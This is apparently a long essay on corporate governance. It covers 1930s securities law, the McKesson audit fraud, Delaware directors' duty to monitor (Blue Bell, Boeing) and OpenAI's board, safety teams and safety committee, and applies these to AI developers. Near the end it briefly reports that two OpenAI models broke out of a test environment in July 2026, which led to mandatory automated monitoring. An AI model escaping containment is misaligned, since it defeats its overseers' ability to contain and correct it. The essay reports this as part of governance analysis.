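Damages are based on the fall in the security's value. Suppose an investor pays the offering price of $20 a share, the truth comes out, and the share is worth $8 when she sues. She can claim $12. If the defendants prove that $5 of the fall came from a slump in the whole market, they owe her $7. Any one defendant may have to pay the full sum and then collect from the others, although since 1995 an outside director who did not know of the falsehood usually pays only part of it. Any agreement in which buyers sign away these rights is void.

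Business fought the Securities Act's civil liabilities hard. Opponents warned that the Act would drive bankers, directors and officers into retirement and make new capital unobtainable, according to *Protecting the Investor* (1934) by William O. Douglas, a Yale law professor who supported regulation. In June 1934 Congress eased the liabilities. It held directors to the standard of a prudent man instead of a trustee, let defendants subtract losses that had other causes, and cut the maximum time buyers had to sue from ten years to three. But Joel Seligman found in *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System* (1983) that almost none of the critics questioned the need for compulsory disclosure itself.

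### Annual reports and certified accounts

A registration statement describes a company at the time it sells securities, but most investors buy their shares later, from one another. To justify requiring regular reports from companies, Congress declared in the *Securities Exchange Act of 1934* that this trading was "affected with a national public interest", a phrase close to the one the Supreme Court had used in *Munn v. Illinois* to uphold price limits.

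Companies with securities listed on a national exchange had to keep their registration information reasonably current and file annual and quarterly reports in the form the SEC prescribed. The SEC could require that independent public accountants certify the annual reports, according to the text of section 13 on the legal website Justia.

Congress could have used government auditors, but it chose private accountants whom the companies would hire and pay. According to the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 079*, a congressional committee discussed at some length whether the benefit to investors and the public would justify the expense to industry. Congress was much less clear about what an auditor had to find. The foreword to Wiesen's *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (1978) noted that people still disagreed about what Congress had intended.

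### Douglas on boards that managers control

Shareholders learn from disclosure what managers have done, but somebody still has to act on that information. Douglas, who became SEC chairman in 1937 and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Directors Who Do Not Direct* (June 1934) that the board of directors could not act on it as long as managers controlled the board.

His main example was the Texas Corporation, an oil company with about 90,000 stockholders. Two factions on its board had fallen out, and the chairman arranged for a committee of stockholders to investigate. Executives had held a majority of the board's seats from 1909 to 1926, and since then they had needed only one or two allies to control it. The investigators thought that most of the board's decisions had been wise, but they objected to several things the managers had done:

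- Executives had received large sums under profit-sharing plans that the company never put to a stockholders' vote.
- In 1930, as share prices collapsed, a small executive committee decided to help officers and employees who were in debt to banks and brokers. The loans reached $2.5 million. The president told the company's secretary not to report the decision to the board, and some directors learned of it only from the investigators.
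- When one faction called for a special stockholders' meeting, the managers spent company money on a campaign against it. They asked employees who owned shares whether they had signed in support, and gave those who had a form for withdrawing their signatures.

The investigators recommended that executives hold no more than four of the fifteen board seats. Douglas agreed, and wanted a statute requiring that a majority of directors own stock in the company but not work for it. These directors would set broad financial and commercial policy and supervise the managers, but would not run the business. Some reformers thought that a company needing outside expertise should hire consultants instead. Douglas replied that consultants could not protect stockholders from the managers, because they worked for the managers and had no vote.

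He did not think outside directors were enough, and he had evidence from England. Horace Samuel, a critic of English company law, had found a 1932 newspaper advertisement inviting a "Titled Gentleman" to become a company's director. Such men reassured investors with their names. Though they were outsiders, they were not independent, because they accepted whatever information the managers gave them and depended on the managers for their fees.

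Managers could fill a board with friendly outsiders because they controlled the proxies, the voting forms that most shareholders signed and gave them. Douglas doubted, as Dodd would in 1942, that telling shareholders more about the candidates would help much. He also rejected a government commission that would control the proxies, because he thought no agency was wise enough to judge managers' abilities.

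Douglas proposed a permanent, non-profit investors' association chartered by Congress. It would collect members' votes and money, investigate companies, speak at their meetings and go to court. He wanted the government to give it prestige without running it. Britain already had a private Shareholders Protection Association, which had intervened successfully four times in its first six months. Without such a body, Douglas wrote, every other measure would be "quite deficient if not wholly illusory".

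Congress did not create the association or require a majority of outside directors. It let the SEC regulate proxy solicitation, but managers continued to nominate the candidates. Other parts of Douglas's programme did better. He had wanted companies to put facts such as directors' pay and loans in reports that shareholders received, rather than in "some dusty file in Washington", and later rules moved in that direction.

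Douglas's independent directors were also meant to serve stockholders. He complained that directors and their lawyers showed an "amazing absence of social consciousness", but he expected this to change only through slow education, which legal controls could speed up. He proposed no equivalent of the investors' association for workers or consumers.

### Industries that write their own rules

Gerard Swope of General Electric had proposed in September 1931 that industries govern themselves under the supervision of a federal agency. Companies with fifty or more employees that did business across state lines would join trade associations. Each association would adopt common accounting methods and try to match production to demand. Employers and workers would share the cost of pensions, life insurance and unemployment insurance. Swope wanted the whole industry to act together because a company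 that paid for such benefits alone could lose customers to cheaper rivals. But the same cooperation could also let companies limit production and raise prices, and President Hoover rejected the plan as a scheme for monopoly.

Roosevelt tried something similar in the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933. It was an experiment in corporatism, in which organised industries help the government to manage the economy. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* (Bratton, 2020) names Berle as a leading advocate of this approach. Trade associations drafted codes of fair competition that set minimum wages, maximum hours and rules of trade. Once the president approved a code, it had the force of law for the whole industry, including companies that had opposed it, and breaking it was a crime. The Act exempted the codes from the antitrust laws and gave workers a right to organise.

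Industries produced more than 500 codes in under two years. The larger companies usually had the most influence over the drafting, and many codes restricted price-cutting. Even Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, a Democrat who wanted more control of corporations, conceded that the main complaint came from small businessmen, who were subject to rules meant for large companies.

The Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were small businessmen of this kind. The government prosecuted them under New York's live poultry code for offences that included breaking its wage and hour rules, letting customers pick out individual birds, and selling an unfit chicken. In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions. It held that Congress had let the president make law through the codes without giving him adequate standards to follow, and that the brothers' sales were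 too local for Congress to regulate as interstate commerce. Chief Justice Hughes also wrote that Congress could not hand its lawmaking power to trade associations, even on the grounds that they knew their industries best.

Three years later Congress created a form of self-regulation that lasted. The Maloney Act of June 1938 dealt with brokers who traded securities "over the counter", directly with one another and with customers, and so escaped the exchanges' rules. Time magazine counted more than 9,000 active dealers. They were now supposed to form associations, draw up rules, elect officers and police themselves, subject to SEC approval.

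This was a much narrower grant of power than the recovery codes. Congress required the rules to prevent fraud and promote fair dealing, among other things, and forbade an association to use them to fix prices or minimum profits. The SEC could refuse to register an association, cancel its rules, and reverse its penalties, and a dealer who lost before the SEC could go to court. Membership was voluntary, but members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so most dealers had a strong reason to join.

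Only one association ever registered under the Act, the National Association of Securities Dealers, in 1939. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public, and in 2007 the association combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for brokers, sets their qualifying examinations, inspects their firms, and can fine them or bar them from the industry. The firms pay for FINRA, and the SEC must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

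An industry body of this sort has expert staff and does not depend on Congress for money, but the firms it polices have a say in running it. The SEC's power to overrule FINRA is therefore important as a check on favouritism and as the legal basis for the arrangement. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. That ruling also bears on how much power the AI companies' planned standards body could have.

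### Nineteen million dollars of missing drugs

In December 1938 investors learned that the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, were partly fabricated. Its president, Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under assumed names, two as company employees and the third by running sham businesses outside it.

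The brothers could report as much Canadian crude drug trade as they liked, because the suppliers, the sales agent and the bank involved were either inventions or fronts. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses. W. W. Smith & Company then sold the drugs abroad for McKesson, and Manning & Company, a Montreal banking firm, collected the customers' money and paid the suppliers.

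The SEC held hearings and published its conclusions in December 1940, and its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) reprint a summary. The company had reported assets of more than $87 million at the end of 1937. About $19 million of this did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million that customers supposedly owed, and $75,000 in the bank. The books for that year also showed $18.2 million of invented sales. By the time the fraud came out, the fictitious assets had grown to about $21 million. Coster shot himself on 16 December 1938, according to Time's *McKesson Leaves the Court*.

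Price, Waterhouse & Co., one of the best-known accounting firms, had audited Coster's businesses for 14 years. Its staff charged 21,000 hours to the 1937 audit alone, according to a letter the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members. They compared invoices, shipping notices, stock records and bank statements, which agreed with one another because the same family had forged them.

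The auditors skipped two checks that would probably have exposed the fraud. They never looked at the stock, although until 1935 it was supposedly at the company's own plant in Connecticut, and they did not question the employees who were meant to have counted it. They also raised the idea of writing to customers to confirm their debts, but Coster asked them not to, and they did not. The customers were real foreign firms that had never done this kind of business with McKesson, so an honest reply from any of them would have denied the debt.

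Outside confirmation is useful only if the person who gives it is independent. The auditors wrote to the five Canadian suppliers that were supposedly holding McKesson's drugs, but the replies confirming this were also forged. The SEC concluded that a more detailed audit of the same records would only have covered more forged documents. An outside evaluation of an AI model based only on the developer's own test reports would have the same weakness, however many reports it covered.

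Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could catch a conspiracy led by a company's president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the expense of looking for them. The SEC agreed that the firm had broadly followed the accepted procedures of the time, but found that its staff had not been alert or inquisitive enough. It also said that detecting gross overstatements was a major purpose of an audit, even when the highest officers were responsible. Because the accounting profession had by then made it normal practice to observe inventory and confirm customers' debts, the SEC decided not to write detailed auditing rules itself unless experience showed that it had to.

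The investigators also found that Coster or his comptroller had hired the auditors by letter every year. The directors rarely took part and did not know what was in the detailed report, which went to Coster. The SEC recommended that stockholders elect the auditors, and that a committee of directors who were not officers choose the nominees and arrange the work. Auditors who gave up an engagement would have to tell the stockholders why.

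Companies were slow to set up audit committees. By 1967 only 24% of those in one business survey had one, according to *Audit Committees* (Loomis, 1978), a speech by an SEC commissioner. The figure reached 90% in 1977, after American companies had admitted bribing foreign officials and the SEC had made some of them create committees in settlements. The New York Stock Exchange required its American companies to have audit committees of independent directors from 30 June 1978, and Congress extended the requirement to nearly all listed companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the exchange's original rule, each board judged for itself whether its members were independent.

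### Federal licences for corporations

The securities laws left the rest of company law to the states. Because a company can incorporate in one state and do business in all of them, some states, first New Jersey and later Delaware, competed for incorporation fees by offering managers permissive laws. Reformers had been trying to replace this system with federal charters since before the First World War, as Hutchison describes in *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation*, but had failed.

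Senator O'Mahoney took up the idea again in a letter to Roosevelt in January 1937. The Supreme Court had just struck down another minimum wage law, and some of Roosevelt's supporters wanted to amend the Constitution. O'Mahoney thought this was unnecessary. He argued that a charter is a contract with the government, so the government could ask a company to respect the rights of workers, investors and consumers in return for the privilege of incorporation. An individual employer had constitutional protections that a corporation could not claim. O'Mahoney estimated that corporations carried on 90% of the commerce that Congress wanted to regulate.

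William Borah, a Republican senator, introduced his *Corporation Licensing Act of 1937* ten days after the letter. A corporation would need a licence from the Federal Trade Commission to do business across state lines, and would have to file annual reports certified by independent accountants. The commission would have to refuse a licence to an unlawful monopoly, and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the Act. Borah and O'Mahoney then worked on a joint bill. According to a *Memo on and Analysis of O'Mahoney-Borah bill* (1937), licensing was a first step towards federal incorporation of all companies in interstate commerce.

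The summary that Comstock (1938), president of the Merchants' Association of New York, sent to the senators shows that the joint bill went much further than disclosure. A company could lose its licence if it employed children under 16, paid women less than men for about equal work, or interfered with unions. Companies formed after the Act could not hold shares in other companies except their own subsidiaries. A company that broke the conditions could lose its licence and its right to sue in federal courts, and individuals faced fines and, for wilful violations, up to five years in prison.

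The merchants called this dictatorship. They predicted that the licensing bureaucracy would soon cost $50 million a year, and objected that the commission would act as accuser and judge in the same case. They also pointed out that the exemption for companies with assets of $100,000 or less was unreliable, since the commission could bring in a small company that gained a competitive advantage from its exemption. Small businesses' experience with the recovery codes made this a fair criticism. The complaint about the commission's powers was less fair to Borah's own bill, which let a company appeal most orders to a federal court. The judges did, however, have to accept findings of fact supported by substantial evidence.

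Neither bill became law. Business was hostile, and Roosevelt's attempt to add justices to the Supreme Court in 1937 had split the Democrats. ProQuest's *75th Congress* describes how Republicans and conservative Democrats were then able to block several of his administration's own proposals. The bills also covered monopoly, labour, finance and corporate structure at once, so each group had a different reason to object.

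The constitutional argument for licensing also disappeared. In the spring of 1937 the Supreme Court upheld a state minimum wage law and the federal law protecting unions, so Congress no longer had to use corporate licences to reach employers. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum wage and restricted child labour directly. Congress did not pass an equal pay law for women until 1963.

Licensing would have given the government a say in nearly everything a large company did, but officials would probably have hesitated to use its main penalty, taking away the licence. For a big manufacturer, that would have hurt workers and shareholders more than the managers who had broken the rules, as dissolution would have done under the German law of the same year.

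### What managers still decided

By 1940, managers of listed companies could no longer decide whether to publish accounts, how often to report, or whether to have an outside audit. They still decided what to make, what to charge, whom to employ and how much risk to take. They also chose the auditors and, by collecting shareholders' proxy votes, usually the directors. They kept some discretion over disclosure too, because they judged whether a fact was material before any lawsuit could challenge its omission.

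Investors were easier to protect than workers or the public, because their losses were in money and accountants could already check the figures. Honest companies and dealers also stood to gain, since people are more willing to buy when they trust a prospectus. Workers and the public had no comparable document to rely on, and their interests more often conflicted directly with profit. A company required to disclose its factory's accident record would not have had to make the factory safer.

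Workers and consumers did better under specific statutes of the kind Dodd came to prefer. In the autumn of 1937 a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred people. The manufacturer had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required such a test. Officials could seize the medicine only because its label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. On 25 June 1938 Roosevelt signed the Maloney Act, the Fair Labor Standards Act and a law that required the maker of a new drug to send the government evidence of its safety before selling it.

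## What shareholders can enforce today under Delaware law

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who made no attempt to find out whether the company's products were dangerous, but they can rarely do anything about directors who knew of a danger and decided to accept it. Company law came to treat safety as a duty directors owe shareholders long after the federal drug law of 1938 made manufacturers answerable to the government for it.

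### The duty to monitor

Caremark International, a health-care company, paid about $250 million in fines and repayments in the mid-1990s because its employees had been paying doctors to send it patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, head of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, approved a settlement that brought the company no money, because he thought the shareholders had a weak case. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of lawbreaking reaches them. Lawyers call suits over this duty Caremark claims.

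The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties after its staff failed to report the suspicious transactions of two men who were defrauding investors. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains that the directors were not liable because nothing had warned the board, though the staff's failure was clear in hindsight. The court also classed the duty to monitor as part of the duty of loyalty, so the charter clauses that block most suits over carelessness do not block Caremark claims.

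A shareholder can establish a breach in either of two ways:

- The directors made no effort to set up a system for reporting the risk to them.
- They set up a system but consciously ignored it, usually by disregarding warnings, which judges call red flags.

Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Directors who monitored badly but thought they were doing their job are not liable under either. The shareholder must also connect the failure to a loss the company suffered.

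To show that asking the board to sue would be futile, the shareholder must give specific facts suggesting that a majority of the directors are likely to be liable, before being able to question them under oath. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Most claims fail at this stage because nearly every large company can show that some committee received reports.

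### Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream

In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker incorporated in Delaware, recalled all its products because listeria bacteria had spread through its plants. Three people died. The company laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it had to take new investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders. One shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives.

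Managers had received many warnings. In 2009 federal inspectors saw condensation dripping into ice-cream cartons at the Texas plant, and found a drip there again the next year. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the complaint, the board heard about none of them. In February 2015 Texas officials told the company that they too had found listeria in its products. The directors met six days later and did not discuss it.

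In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal of a shareholder's suit against Blue Bell's directors. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject at its meetings, and did not expect managers to pass on safety reports. Chief Justice Strine, writing for the court, reasoned that a company that makes only ice cream depends on customers' confidence that its product is safe to eat, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor safety.

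Blue Bell argued that it followed federal food rules, which require a written safety plan. The court answered that a company can comply with such rules without its board monitoring safety. An AI developer's directors would probably get the same answer if they pointed to a safety framework that managers had written and sent to a regulator but the board had never discussed.

To pursue his claim against the two executives, Marchand had to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors. The lower court thought he had done so for only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, W. J. Rankin, who owed his career at Blue Bell to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after him.

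The 2019 ruling only allowed the case to continue. A separate suit over the outbreak settled for $60 million in 2020. In December 2025 a judge rejected Blue Bell's argument that the settlement had also released the claims in Marchand's suit, which his estate had taken over after he died. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes the trial that began in February 2026 as the first to test the limits of oversight claims.

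Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that Paul Kruse, then chief executive, stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Kruse, who had earlier pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, told the court that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. The directors would still very probably win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026, more than eleven years after the recall.

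### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737 to compete with Airbus, and they tended to tilt the plane's nose upward. Boeing added software to push the nose down, but the software relied on a single sensor, and the company told pilots and regulators too little about it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

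Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, set out what the shareholders had pieced together about the board:

- It had five standing committees, and none of them was responsible for the safety of aircraft.
- Boeing had an internal body that handled safety complaints, but it had no line of communication to the directors.
- When the board approved the new plane in 2011, no director asked whether the larger engines were safe, according to three people who were there.
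- The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, in half a page that called the fleet safe.

Zurn let the case against the directors go ahead on the claims that they had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and ignored an obvious red flag after it. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue the officers. She also dismissed the complaint that the board had let Muilenburg leave with unvested shares worth about $38.6 million.

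All this rested on the shareholders' allegations, which no trial tested. The parties settled for $237.5 million, according to the legal website JD Supra. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. Boeing estimated in 2020 that the disaster had already cost it more than $22.5 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the loss. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

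### Directors who know the risk

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Nobody died, but shareholders sued again. They alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. Boeing's lawyers, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said the shareholders also alleged that the directors had approved production targets the factories could not meet safely or lawfully.

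Zurn dismissed this second case in August 2026. After the two crashes, the board had created an aerospace safety committee (Wachtell Lipton, 2026), and reports of problems now reached the directors. The court would not second-guess the directors' judgment about how to respond. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag now counts only if it clearly points to illegality or imminent damage to the company, the directors consciously ignore it, and it is closely related to the harm that follows.

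The Court of Chancery had made the same distinction before. In 2009 it dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The signs pointed to bad investments, and the judge refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The full board had apparently gone two years without discussing cybersecurity, but a committee had been briefed on it, and the shareholders could not name a law that the company had broken. That case is probably a closer precedent for AI than the aircraft or ice cream cases, because the harm came from criminals who misused software.

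Suppose managers tell an AI company's board that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar accident. The directors read the test results, argue about them, and approve the release. If no law forbids the release, shareholders have no realistic Caremark claim, even if the accident happens. They would have a much stronger claim if the managers had never told the board about the risk and the board had never asked. If a statute prohibits the release and the directors know it, they breach their duty by approving it, however profitable the model is.

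Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law that would require AI startups to have a board safety committee. With such a committee, Blue Bell's directors might have learned of the listeria in time. But a committee also protects directors in court, as Boeing's second case shows, and would not oblige anyone to hold back a model.

### What new AI laws and verdicts could add

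New AI safety statutes should help shareholders, because courts take lawbreaking more seriously than bad judgment. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that learned of violations and did nothing would now be tolerating illegal conduct, whereas before the law it would only have been letting a voluntary promise lapse. Shareholders would still have to prove that the directors knew of the violations and that the violations harmed the company. If the only harm was a fine the company could easily afford, there would be little loss to sue over.

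*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, similarly argues that once juries treat a design as unreasonably dangerous, directors can no longer regard consumer safety as an ordinary business risk and must monitor it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The presentation compares the effect of such verdicts to that of the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules.

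This seems right for injuries that are already common enough to produce lawsuits. For a rare disaster, a verdict would come too late, but a statute can impose the duty beforehand.

As of early December 2026, no shareholder seems to have brought a Caremark suit over the safety of a frontier model. The law firm Akerman, in a paper on companies that overstate their use of AI, also found no final Delaware decision applying the doctrine in that area. The nearest case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 over harm to a user. The plaintiffs allege that features of the GPT-4o model encouraged psychological dependence, and that OpenAI refused its safety team more testing time to launch before a competitor. If that is true, a shareholder would want to know whether the directors heard about the refusal.

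Shareholders could also sue executives. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that officers, like directors, have a duty to monitor, and it refused to dismiss a claim against the company's former head of human resources. A developer's head of safety would presumably have the same duty within their department, including a duty to pass serious warnings upward.

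### Public benefit corporations

In 2013 Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted. The statute requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that benefit.

This resembles the trusteeship for the community that Dodd wanted in 1932, but Delaware's statute says that directors owe no duty to the people affected, or to anyone else with an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

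The two figures are equal at a company worth $100 million, and above that the listing makes an enormous difference:

| Value of the company | Stake needed before listing | Stake needed after listing |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $2 million |

The last row is realistic for a frontier developer. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* puts the stake of OpenAI's nonprofit parent at about 26%, worth about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. While such a company is private, a suit would take a million people with $10,000 of shares each, compared with 200 after a listing. Before a listing, only insiders and very large investors such as Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI, can easily reach $10 billion, and they have little reason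 to demand that the company earn less.

A shareholder who gets into court then faces a standard very close to the business judgment rule. A director satisfies the balancing duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Since 2020, the statute has also provided that a failure to balance does not by itself count as bad faith or disloyalty, unless the charter says otherwise. Directors whose charter excuses carelessness would therefore probably pay no damages, and a successful plaintiff could expect at most a court order.

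The form is more useful to directors who want to be cautious, since it gives them a second answer to a shareholder who complains about lost profits. Wrigley's lawyers did not need it, but it may matter more when a company is up for sale, because the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must then usually seek the best price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that AI companies have been guarding against the wrong people, because the strongest pressure for profit comes from employees and business partners with a large stake in the company's future earnings. They can apply that pressure without suing, by resigning or withdrawing their computing power.

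The 2% rule applies only to suits over how directors balance competing interests. Someone who owned a single share at the time of the wrong can still bring a Caremark claim against the directors of a public benefit corporation, whether or not the company is listed.

### The 2025 amendments

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder to collect evidence for such claims. A shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect some of a company's records before suing, which is how most plaintiffs find the specific facts judges demand. The amendments limit this right mainly to formal documents, such as board minutes and materials directors received. A shareholder can get more if the company has no minutes or if the shareholder meets a demanding test. Bloomberg Law calls the change a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims, at a time when some well-known companies were leaving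 the state.

The new limits would have made little difference to Marchand, whose best evidence was a series of board minutes that never mentioned listeria. The Boeing shareholders also had internal emails, including one in which Muilenburg worried, days after the Lion Air crash, that a change to the flight manual might become "a compliance item that restricts near-term deliveries". Shareholders would now find it much harder to get emails like that before filing suit. At an AI developer, the frankest warnings are probably in messages between researchers and executives, which shareholders would also struggle to get.

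The amendments also relaxed the rules on deals in which a controlling owner has a personal interest. Approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of the other shareholders now protects most of these deals from a review of their fairness. Previously the owner needed both, and still does for a deal that takes the company private.

The Section 144 safe harbor has limits. In August 2026 a judge refused at an early stage to apply it to the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener company, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Declines To Apply Section 144 Safe Harbors* (2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that the board was grossly negligent and that the shareholders had voted on misleading information. The judge still dismissed the claims against all but two defendants. Neither the safe harbor nor this case has much to do with safety decisions.

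So the legislature narrowed shareholders' remedies but left the duty to monitor unchanged. A company that still finds Delaware law too burdensome can reincorporate elsewhere. Texas presumes by statute that directors act in good faith. Since 2025 it has also let listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for anyone bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $500 billion, 3% is $15 billion.

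## OpenAI's safety teams, safety committee and nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations, with no shareholders. Its directors owed their duties of care and loyalty to its purpose of developing AI that would benefit the public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of a charity's duties.

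Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed, so from 2019 it created for-profit subsidiaries and raised money by selling stakes in them, and employees received stakes too. The charity's board still controlled the whole organization. Investors accepted caps on their returns of up to 100 times their investment, and one subsidiary's partnership agreement put the charity's purpose above profit. On its website, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

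The cap on investors' returns was a weaker restraint than it sounds. Someone who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, and until they reached that limit they would want more profit as much as any other investor. The board's power to overrule investors or dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the mission mattered more.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, had almost no warning.

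Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and Microsoft then offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

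Nobody had gone to court, and the directors could legally have refused to bring Altman back. But Microsoft would have had most of the staff, a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, with no duty to the charity's mission. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that Altman's return was the lesser evil. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale would soon have let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

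The evidence is mixed on whether these events were a victory of profit over safety, as people often describe them. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that concern about product safety or the pace of development was not the cause. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Still, the directors gave no safety reason at the time, so employees had little cause to take their side.

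### The safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it was smaller than many people assumed. If OpenAI had 100 units then, it owed the team 20. If its supply later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of the total.

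In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never delivered the 20% it had pledged. No one could enforce the pledge. The researchers could resign, and several did, but outsiders did not have the figures to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

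In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. By December 2025 it was looking for a new head of preparedness to run capability tests and recommend limits on releases, according to a job listing described by SiliconANGLE (2025). Johannes Heidecke, who led safety, left in July 2026. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish report, says the safety department then came under Mia Glaese, a vice president in charge of both research and safety, with Saachi Jain as its interim head.

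Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the July merger would give safety engineers a much earlier say in decisions about models and launches. That is plausible, because a team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little about it. The drawback is that the safety staff now report to someone who also has to deliver research results. About two months later, Jain publicly explained why OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the merger had evidently not silenced the department.

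After two of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI required automated monitoring of all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that this takes about 20% of the computing power being monitored. The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence. The new arrangement is probably sturdier than Superalignment's, because researchers cannot run these experiments without the monitoring, while Superalignment had to ask for its share of computing power. OpenAI still sets the rule itself.

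### The Safety and Security Committee

The board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, days after Superalignment ended. Altman was one of its first members, which made it poorly suited to supervising him. In September 2024 he left, and OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. OpenAI said the committee would be briefed on the safety tests of major models and could delay a release until it was satisfied.

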